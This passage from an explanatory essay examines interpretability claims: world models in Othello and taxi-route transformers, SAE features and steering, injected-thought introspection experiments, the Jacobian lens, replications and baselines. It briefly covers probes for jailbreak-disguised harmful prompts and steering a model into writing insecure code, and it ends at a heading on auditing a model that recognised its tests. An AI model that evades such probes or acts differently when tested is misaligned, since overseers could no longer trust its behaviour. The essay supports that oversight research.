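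The revised wording is clearly better. The paper makes a weaker claim after adding evidence, when authors might be expected to make a stronger one. Other researchers have also narrowed their claims after publication, but few of those changes are as easy to see.

The public announcement matched the first version. Gurnee's thread on X from 4 October 2023, reproduced in the blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023), announced "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2!" While the discussion was still going on, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the paper had 1.6 million views on X. Many of the people who saw it there probably never saw the revised abstract.

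Marcus, in *muddles about models*, had little doubt about the results but objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". That was a fair criticism of the first version, which supported its claim about world models only with correlations. The later interventions partly answer it. Marcus also agreed with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that everything depends on what one means by a "model".

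*More than Correlation* (2023), a follow-up by other researchers that set out to test for causal effects, repeats the strong version of the claim, citing Gurnee and Tegmark among the evidence that Llama models "also learn the world model". In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues define a spatial world model as a linear representation of physical space and the arrangement of objects. They did run interventions, but a model could meet that definition without using the representation, so readers who see the term in a title should check how the paper defines it.

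### Two routes to the same corner

Neither a good probe nor a list of legal predictions shows that a model is coherent. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full.

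"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests and applies them to models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

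The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The model should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the model gave every step a probability above 1% after the other. If any continuation failed, the model failed for that pair. The distinction test compares routes to different places and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are possible from only one of them. The researchers also replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

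| Training routes | Legal next turns | Position decoded by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The first two models did very well on legal turns and probes, but their performance dropped sharply when one turn in ten was a detour. The random-walk model handled detours much better, but still failed the compression test half the time. It scored 100% when the researchers checked only the next turn after each route, so its failures appeared over longer continuations. The researchers also drew the map implied by its routes, which had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They got a much more accurate map from routes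 on the true map with random errors added at the same rate.

Vafa and colleagues then tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction, and 97% of its games stayed valid when one move in ten was replaced with a random legal move. The version trained on real championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and only 5% of its games stayed valid under the same test. Yet probes can read the board from both versions, with error rates of 1.7% and 9.4% at the best layer. Anyone who cites Othello-GPT as proof of a world model should therefore specify which version they mean. The result also shows that a patchwork of local rules can behave coherently.

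The same researchers found similar gaps in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues fully determined the answer, but it scored 0.21 for compression because it often accepted a further clue after one set of statements and rejected it after another set with the same meaning. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

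### Orbits without Newton

A world model should also help with new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were accurate even for systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small amount of data to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should learn this easily, but the transformer predicted the forces poorly. The formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the data the researchers used.

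Their general method is to train copies of a model on many small, artificial tasks and see how each copy generalises. In Othello, for instance, they could give each board position a random label, 0 or 1, show the model a few examples, and compare its predictions for other games. Two scores summarise the results:

respecting state = how often predictions agree for inputs in the same state

distinguishing state = how often predictions differ for inputs in different states

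Both measures are necessary, because a model that always output 1 would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. The Othello models tended to group boards by which moves were legal next rather than by where the discs were. That grouping is enough to predict the next legal move, but it loses information that another task might need.

The orbit result is a strong reason not to infer knowledge of physical laws from accurate predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what such models could learn. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so each planet followed a simple ellipse, which Kepler could predict very well before Newton explained it. The transformer therefore had little need to learn about forces. The test also measures how a model adapts to new training, not what its activations contain.

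### An accurate map and a lost driver

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas published the most detailed reply to the taxi results, *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the random-walk model and found a good internal map. At 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this map, they picked pairs of intersections one turn from the destination, then edited the activations to "teleport" the taxi from one to the other. The model chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they used random intersections instead. A separate probe predicted, with 89% accuracy, which intersection a turn would lead to.

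According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model errs because it loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in the activations. Long rides that are still far from their destination were very rare in training, and on these rides the signal for the true position weakens and another intersection's signal can exceed it. In the compression test, they could decode the correct shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that the model failed.

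A tourist with an accurate map can still take a wrong turn, so a model's wrong turns don't prove that its map is wrong. But this defence could excuse any failure, so it needs to be tested. Beckmann and colleagues tested it by strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout each ride. Success on detours rose from 63% to 72%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, though many failures remain.

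Their defence also covers only one of the three kinds of model. They could reliably decode just 13% and 17% of intersections in the models trained on shortest routes, so the original verdict on those still looks right. For the random-walk model, the two teams are partly answering different questions. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the world as allowing exactly the valid routes, while Beckmann and colleagues ask what the model stores and how it uses that information. They suggest studying "world modeling" as several abilities that can develop unevenly, which is more informative than a yes or no, although someone relying on the model for directions would still care mostly about its wrong turns.

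### The language moves into companies

Li and colleagues did the Othello work at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern, and Gurnee and Tegmark did the Llama-2 work at MIT. Some researchers from this line of work have since moved to companies, which now use the same vocabulary. Gurnee went to Anthropic and became first author of the J-space paper. Nanda worked on Othello-GPT as an independent researcher and then went to Google DeepMind.

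*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, November 2025) makes the claim in its title. The team, which includes John Langford of Microsoft Research, trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. They used the Manhattan taxi task but changed the test so that it didn't require planning further ahead than the training routes did. This was sensible because failures would then be more likely to reflect a faulty map than poor planning, but it means readers can't compare their scores directly with those of Vafa and colleagues.

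Beckmann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training, using models of the same size and the same tests. The new method gave a better street map, with 95% of turns leading to the right intersection according to the probe, up from 82%. It also represented the intersections in somewhat fewer dimensions, which fits the word "compact". Behaviour hardly changed, with compression going from 0.52 to 0.56 and success on detours from 77.5% to 78.5%. "Compact world models" is a defensible name for what the method improves, but readers shouldn't take it to mean reliable navigation, because the model still fails on about one detour ride in five.

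## Finding out whether a result has been reproduced

Two research teams could test each other's explanations of the taxi models because anyone can train such a model and look inside it, but nobody outside Anthropic can do this with Claude. When someone says that other researchers have reproduced a company's result, readers should therefore ask exactly what those researchers repeated.

Researchers who say they have reproduced a result may have rerun the original code on the original model, which catches bugs, chance results and reporting errors. They may have applied the same method to another model, which shows whether the result depends on something peculiar to the first. Or they may have tested the general claim under new conditions, for instance by adding a control that the original researchers left out. New conditions matter because a flawed experiment can give the same misleading result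 every time someone repeats it.

Outsiders can't exactly rerun an experiment on a model whose weights the company keeps private. Customers can send Claude text and read its answers, but they can't record or change its activations. Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens (the tool from the J-space paper that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say), but outsiders can run it only on other models. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that they couldn't directly replicate another Anthropic experiment for the same reason. Readers have to trust that the company's own staff checked for bugs.

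That leaves open-weight models, which are often smaller, and a failure on a smaller model is hard to interpret. The original claim may be wrong, but the model may also lack the ability in question, the method may need different settings, or the replicators may have made a mistake. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about Claude is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that a small open-weight model has a 40% chance of showing the same effect if the claim is true, and a 10% chance if it's false. Then

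P(claim is true | small model fails) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4

P(claim is true | small model succeeds) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

A failed reproduction lowers the reader's confidence only from 50% to 40%, while a successful one raises it to 80%. If the open model were about as capable as Claude and showed a true effect 90% of the time, a failure would lower confidence to 10%.

### Features and steering on Llama

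In its 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic claimed that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models and that researchers can use these features to steer the models. In one example, the model answered "Walk" when asked for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. After the researchers set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum activation, it answered "Walk across the bridge".

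Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested both claims on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, using SAEs that were already public. They had to assume that similar models learn similar features. Anthropic has assumed this too in its own publications, so it can hardly object to the test in principle. However, it could fairly reply that a small model with different SAEs may give worse features than Claude 3 Sonnet.

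As a working standard, Ronge and colleagues call a feature interpretable if it responds reliably when a concept appears in a text and if changing the feature changes the part that the concept plays in the output. The second condition matters because a label can fit the texts that activate a feature and still be a poor guide to what happens when someone increases the feature's activation, as with OpenAI's neuron explanations.

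Ronge and colleagues got basic feature extraction and steering to work on Llama, but steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. Some features activated in unexpected ways, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that SAEs give compelling demonstrations in selected cases but often lack the reliability that safety-critical uses require.

This result counts against a broad conclusion that someone might draw from Golden Gate Claude, that researchers can now find any concept in a model and turn it up or down. It doesn't refute Anthropic's two narrower claims, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that steering with them is possible. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that not all of its features were cleanly interpretable. Ronge and colleagues describe their work as an initial stress test, and results from one small model can't show how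 fragile steering is in Claude.

In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues tested a more ambitious idea, that SAEs find a complete list of a model's basic concepts. If they did, a large enough SAE would have exactly one feature for each concept, and no feature would split into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some added information that the smaller SAE had missed, and others only repeated information that its features already captured. They then trained another SAE on the feature directions and found that many features split into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

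The features researchers find therefore depend partly on the dictionary size they choose. The claim "Claude has a feature for Einstein" is partly about the SAE, since a smaller one might have contained only features for scientists and for Germans. Leask and colleagues add that SAEs may still be useful, and suggest choosing a size to suit the task.

### Can a model notice an injected thought?

In October 2025, Lindsey reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude can sometimes notice when researchers tamper with its activations. To make a vector for a concept such as "all caps", he subtracted the model's activations on an ordinary text from its activations on a text in capitals. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was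 about.

When the concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. There were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce that result about one time in 20. Lindsey warns in the abstract that the ability is "highly unreliable and context-dependent". He also says that he chose the illustrated examples deliberately, that the model may have made up other details in its answers, and that he hasn't directly shown that the model has the internal representation of its own state that his definition of introspection requires. These warnings are unusually thorough, but readers who see only the title will miss them.

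Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts and almost 88,000 injections. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4–54% of its usable answers and Llama in 4–32%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50.

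The 54% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 20%, because Lindsey counted only trials in which the model also named the right concept. By that standard, Qwen scored 14% at its best layer and Llama 13%. When the models named a wrong concept, it was usually unrelated to the right one. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. If a model does name the right concept, the steering has probably pushed it towards that word. To test this, they stopped steering Qwen at the end of the question. Qwen still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often at most of the later layers.

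Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions in the same format to which the answer was obviously no. At one layer and steering strength, the steered Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than that, which they take as evidence of a real effect, but part of the detection rate is probably due to the steered model's general tendency to agree with strange claims.

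In an earlier version of the paper, they also argued that the model has direct access to its own state, because at some layers it reported injections into itself far more often than into another model. They lost confidence in this argument when they realised the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its reports became similarly rare.

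Other groups found the effect too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek, Douglas and colleagues (2026) replicated it in the smaller Qwen-32B, steering the model only while it processed the first turn of the conversation. By default, the model denied the injection in its written answers, but the probabilities it assigned to possible answers showed that the injection had registered. An experimenter who read only the written answers might have reported a failed replication.

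*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. Gemma's base version, which was not trained as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection in 42% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so it couldn't tell them apart. The ability appeared only after further training. In the finished model, weakening the tendency to refuse raised detection from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%.

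Macar and colleagues also tested whether injections simply push the model towards "yes". They took pairs of concepts, A and B, that the model often detected, and steered once along the direction A − B and once along its opposite, B − A. If a single "yes" direction fully explained the model's reports, at most one of the two could trigger a report. In 23% of pairs, both did. A bias towards "yes" may still contribute, as they acknowledge, but it can't be the whole explanation. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on his work. But the team used open-weight models and published its code, so outsiders can rerun these experiments exactly, which they can't do with the original.

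In the original experiment, every trial was either normal or steered, so a model that reacts to anything odd would look just as good as one that monitors its own activations. Singh and colleagues tested the claim with additional trials in which they left the activations alone and manipulated the prompt instead, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi".

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Anthropic's basic pattern, and Gemma 3 27B largely did, but Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. When Llama and Qwen3 could choose only between "injected" and "not injected", they often described the manipulated prompts as injections. This isn't very damaging, because they couldn't give the right answer. A fairer test added "prompt manipulation" as an option, and the models still couldn't reliably tell injections from prompt manipulation. With one version of the prompt, Llama classified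 real injections correctly 40% of the time and as prompt manipulation 38% of the time.

In the same test, Llama classified only 17% of the manipulated prompts as injections. It gave that answer more than twice as often when there was an injection, so "fails to distinguish" is a little too strong for this version, although a general sensitivity to odd inputs could explain the difference if injections are odder than the manipulated prompts. Singh and colleagues say that success in the original experiment can't establish introspection, and that even a model that passed their harder test might not have it. They don't conclude that models lack introspection.

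These groups largely agree on the behaviour but disagree about what to call it. Anthropic's narrow claim, that some models sometimes report an injection and rarely report one that didn't happen, has held up well. The evidence for calling this "introspective awareness" is weaker, because nobody has ruled out that the reports come from a detector that responds to any sufficiently unusual state.

### A university result that fared worse

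Singh and colleagues also re-examined an introspection claim from university researchers. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations for short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. They used the probe's scores to sort the descriptions into two groups. They then showed the model some descriptions labeled by group and asked it to predict the labels of new ones. It did considerably better than chance, and they took this as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

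A model could also succeed by noticing that one group contained the unethical actions. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the activations, but one that no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the larger group. In another version of the task, a simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings matched or beat the model's predictions.

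This failure is more informative than most because Singh and colleagues used the same open-weight model as the original study, Llama 3.1 8B, so the failure can't be due to a weaker model. It removes the original evidence for introspection, but it doesn't prove that the model can't read its activations, since an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from examples.

They found a similar problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who asked models to predict how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B predicted the strength of its correct belief with 46% accuracy, while a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50%.

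### The Jacobian lens on other models

The most detailed outside test of the Jacobian lens is in Nanda's invited commentary. Anthropic sent him an advance draft, and he and two collaborators tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged over 25 short texts, while Anthropic had used a thousand. The difference probably mattered little, since Anthropic's own tests suggest that ten are almost enough. Nanda says a coding agent that had the paper did the replication pretty well. Testing the method on other models is therefore practical for outsiders.

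Nanda writes that they replicated the "core claims", but the results varied a good deal. Swapping one word direction for another had a weak effect on what the model reported. Telling the model to think of something worked moderately well. The lens found the correct spelling of a mistyped word and the English word for a foreign phrase. It scored poorly at finding an unnamed idea in a passage. Nanda still counts this as a success, because the scoring allowed only one correct word and related words ranked much higher.

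The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?", swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step. In Claude, swapping the unspoken step had worked better in the middle layers, which was evidence that Claude used that step. Nanda suspects that his two-step questions were too easy, and that experimenter error or a weaker model could explain the other failures.

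These explanations are plausible, but Nanda's own tests did worst on multi-step reasoning, including poetry and arithmetic, and he says the experiments on these abilities were among the most convincing in Anthropic's paper. The replication is good evidence that the lens can read meaningful concepts in another company's model, but much weaker evidence that the model reasons with them.

The early, middle and late regions that Anthropic described in Sonnet 4.5 are also harder to find in other models. Anthropic identified them by comparing the geometry of the word directions at different layers. On a chart of these comparisons, a run of similar layers appears as a square block. Hoel says that in the outside analysis of open models mentioned earlier, some models had no sharp blocks and others had too many. Hoel adds that Anthropic hasn't released enough detail for anyone to replicate the figure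 exactly. Nanda, who is far more favourable to the paper, saw four or five blocks in Qwen that were less clean than Claude's.

But the number of blocks depends partly on the tool. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) presents a modified lens that shows only two or three blocks in the same Qwen model. This weakens any argument based on the number of blocks, whether from Anthropic or its critics.

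To find out how a small nudge at an early layer affects the output, the original lens works backwards through all the later layers, and errors can build up on the way. The new R-lens limits these errors by treating some quantities in the backward calculation as constants. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the original lens doesn't show it until layer 14. The R-lens was no better on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size.

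"Sushi" and "Japan" often appear together, so the early reading might only reflect that association. To check whether the models used such concepts, the researchers removed the concepts' directions on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions lowered accuracy much more than removing those from the original lens. Gurnee and colleagues had described the early layers as containing little J-space information. In these open models, at least, the early layers seemed to contain so little partly because of the original lens.

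In October 2026, Anthropic published preliminary notes on a further correction, the J++ lens. The original lens gives equal weight to every position in the sample texts, including some that add a lot of noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each, and combines the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also adopts the R-lens correction and filters out spurious words. According to Anthropic, it finds the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Because the filtering makes the word lists look cleaner, a tidy list isn't by itself evidence of accuracy. Still, Anthropic followed good replication practice by adopting a published correction within months and releasing its code.

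A failed replication on a much smaller model is harder to use as evidence. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a self-described beginner tested how well the Jacobian lens and the simpler logit lens could find the word that GPT-2 itself would predict next. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. It also did worse at predicting words further ahead, which it should be good at.

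The beginner was careful. They checked that their code matched the logit lens where it should, and repeated the test with more data. The Jacobian lens seemed to do better at seven layers, but they found that it was only predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces. The failure is probably real for GPT-2. But it is very weak evidence about Claude, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and the post doesn't test for unspoken steps in reasoning, which are the main interest of Anthropic's paper.

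### The results side by side

| Claim | Who repeated it | Model | What held | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features are interpretable and can steer a model | Ronge and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Basic extraction and steering | Reliability across layers, strengths and contexts |
| SAEs find a model's basic concepts | Leask and colleagues | Open-weight models | Larger SAEs find some new features | A complete list of indivisible features |
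| A model can notice an injected thought | Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B | Detection, with no false alarms in 80 controls | Naming the concept reliably |
| The same | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen-32B | A signal in the output probabilities | By default, the model denied it in words |
| The same | Macar and colleagues, with the original author | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B | Detection with several different prompts | Gemma's base version couldn't do it |
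| The same | Singh and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | The basic pattern in some models | Reliably separating injections from manipulated prompts |
| A model can predict labels based on its activations (Ji-An and colleagues) | Singh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Success with the original labels | Success once the text gave no clues |
| The Jacobian lens reads concepts that the model uses | Nanda and two collaborators | Qwen 3.6 27B | Typos, foreign phrases, weak effects on reports | Poetry, arithmetic, clear use of unspoken steps |
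| Layers form three clear regions | An outsider cited by Hoel | A range of open models | Little | The sharp division into three |
| The Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens | *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* | GPT-2 small and medium | Nothing | Better predictions of the model's words |

These cases can't show how often results replicate overall. They are well-known results that attracted critics and enthusiasts, and nobody knows how many failed attempts on small models went unpublished. Several rows concern the same claim, and most replications were partly successful, so the count would depend on how one grouped the rows and how much success one required. Even if someone had picked four claims at random and three had replicated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 99%. To get a useful estimate, researchers would need to draw a few dozen claims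 at random from companies' releases, decide in advance what would count as success, and publish every attempt.

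## Checking claims that a method is useful

A result can replicate and still have no practical use. When a company says its method helps to catch misuse or audit a model, readers should look for a test that compares the method with the simplest alternative a competent engineer would try, on a task the researchers chose in advance. To find prompts from people planning a cyberattack, for example, an engineer could search for keywords, ask another language model to read each prompt, or train a probe. An SAE that catches 90% of these prompts is a big improvement if the keyword search catches 60%, but not if the search catches 95%. Beating an SAE with random parts, the comparison used by Korznikov and colleagues, is much weaker evidence that a method is useful.

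A small improvement may not justify the cost of running a second language model on every prompt. Readers can also check who ran the comparison, since researchers may spend more time tuning their own method than competing ones.

### Ten predictions about one release

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic work on Claude 3 Sonnet that led to Golden Gate Claude, contains many demonstrations and hardly any tests of this kind. The team trained three SAEs on activations from the model's middle layer. The largest had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were.

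Some features concerned deception, scam emails, unsafe code and biological weapons. When the researchers turned up the feature for unsafe code, Claude wrote a program with a security bug. In another demonstration, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude can't do this, but it responded that it had. When they turned up a feature for internal conflict, its response included the word and an explanation that it couldn't forget.

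On 5 May 2024, 16 days before the release, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what it would contain. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on a prediction market, lists them with his probabilities. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Prediction | Casper's probability | In the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | People look at the texts that activate features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes |
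| | Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| | A hand-picked example of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Repairs | Fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
| | Fixing a new fault that the data did not contain | 5% | No |
| | Making arbitrary edits, not ones suggested by the features | 5% | No |
| Training and protection | Fine-tuning a model through its SAE better than with standard methods | 20% | No |
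| | Showing that a model running through its SAE loses abilities absent from the SAE's data | 20% | No |
| | Detecting anomalies because the SAE reproduces them badly | 15% | No |
| | Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |

Casper scored the paper by giving it 1 − p points for each thing it did and taking away p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was his probability. The total is simply the number of things done minus the number he expected:

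3 − 3.74 = −0.74

He concluded that the paper had underperformed. But he had expected only one of the seven practical results, and his own probabilities implied about a 33% chance of seeing none if the results were independent. The score is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic did badly. His stronger argument is that Anthropic had presented the work as safety research without showing that SAEs could compete with existing tools. He began to worry that "safety washing", presenting research as safety work to improve a company's image, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

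People who replied to Casper pointed out that it was important to learn whether SAEs work on large models, and that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment. Templeton and colleagues give whether SAEs work on large models as their main question. When Casper made a later set of predictions, a Google DeepMind researcher objected that a team with a good practical result would probably publish it separately, so its absence from one paper means little. Manifold's question avoids this problem by allowing a year and counting work by anyone on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved "no" in June 2025, which means only that the person who asked it judged that fewer than eight of the ten had happened.

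Another reader asked whether the steering examples already counted as a practical task. Casper answered that Anthropic had chosen edits to suit its features and hadn't compared them with other ways of changing a model. This is mostly right, though Templeton and colleagues did make one small comparison. For a few concepts, they subtracted the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones, using the same handful of examples that had led them to the SAE feature. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, most of which failed to steer the model. They say they don't yet know whether the SAE features' advantage matters in practice.

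The charge of safety washing is weaker than the complaint about baselines because it concerns motive. One would also expect sincere researchers at an early stage to publish a paper without strong baselines, and these researchers warned readers against inferring too much about safety. Casper's charge is only a suspicion, and he worded it as one.

### Looking for something known

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that his team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025 the team published a test whose results counted against SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They trained on 4,046 prompts and kept 3,850 for a harder test with different datasets and jailbreaks. The harder test included harmless requests that look dangerous, such as one for synonyms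 of the words in a harmful question.

The researchers expected SAEs to do well on the new jailbreaks because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns from its training data. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on the harder test. Single SAE features couldn't fit even the training data well. Combinations of about 20 features fit it but did noticeably worse on the harder test. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations scored 0.04–0.05 lower on the harder test, which suggests that the SAEs discard relevant information.

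The SAEs did help in another way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers then cleaned up the data, which probably improved the linear probe too, so their comparison may understate what the SAEs contributed.

One task isn't enough to show whether a method is useful, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to identifying basketball players. For each task, they trained five standard types of classifier on a model's activations, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates. Comparing the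 two results shows what an engineer would gain from having SAEs available. Choosing on validation data also avoids the mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test.

The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. A method can score best on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried conditions where they thought SAEs might help: as few as two training examples, very uneven classes, up to half the labels randomly flipped, and test data unlike the training data. On average, the SAE probes gave no advantage in any of them.

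Researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse when a classifier could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of classifier could beat a probe on the last token, but didn't consistently beat a probe that could also read the whole prompt. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they call these results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

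### Steering compared with asking

Steering has an even simpler rival, which is to tell the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. They gave each steered model ordinary instructions and had a language model judge its answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

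score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on anything gives 0. Golden Gate Claude would have scored 0 whenever it talked about the bridge and ignored the question. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
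| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting was much better at steering than every other method, including the one Wu and colleagues had invented. The difference between averages beat SAE features at both detection and steering. Essentially the same baseline had failed in Anthropic's small comparison, but here it had 144 examples per concept. The earlier failure may reflect the number of examples rather than a weakness of the method, though the models also differed. The linear probe was excellent at detection but almost useless for steering, so success at one task is poor evidence of success at the other. Counting words also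 scored high on detection, which suggests that the task was fairly easy.

The concepts came from labels that a language model had written for SAE features. Wu and colleagues say that these labels are often shallow and partly responsible for the SAEs' poor results, even though taking the concepts from them might be expected to favour the SAEs. Choosing features with examples raised the detection score in the table from 0.695 to 0.917, which supports their explanation, but it didn't improve steering.

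Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a better supervised procedure and got close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. The low SAE score therefore doesn't reflect the limits of the method. But the subtitle's claim that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines" needs qualifying. In the original results, LoRA was far ahead of the difference between averages but well behind prompting, the simplest baseline. The procedure also loses some of the convenience of SAEs, which are meant to find features without supervision.

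SAEs may be better suited to finding things that nobody thought to look for. A probe needs examples of a known concept. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* notes in its account of Anthropic's release that researchers train an SAE once per model and can then search it for anything, including surprises, with little extra work. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this difference explains much of the conflict in the evidence, because the negative results mostly concern known concepts. Nanda draws the same distinction. The question-mark feature fits this distinction well, though Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe.

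### An audit of a model that recognised the tests

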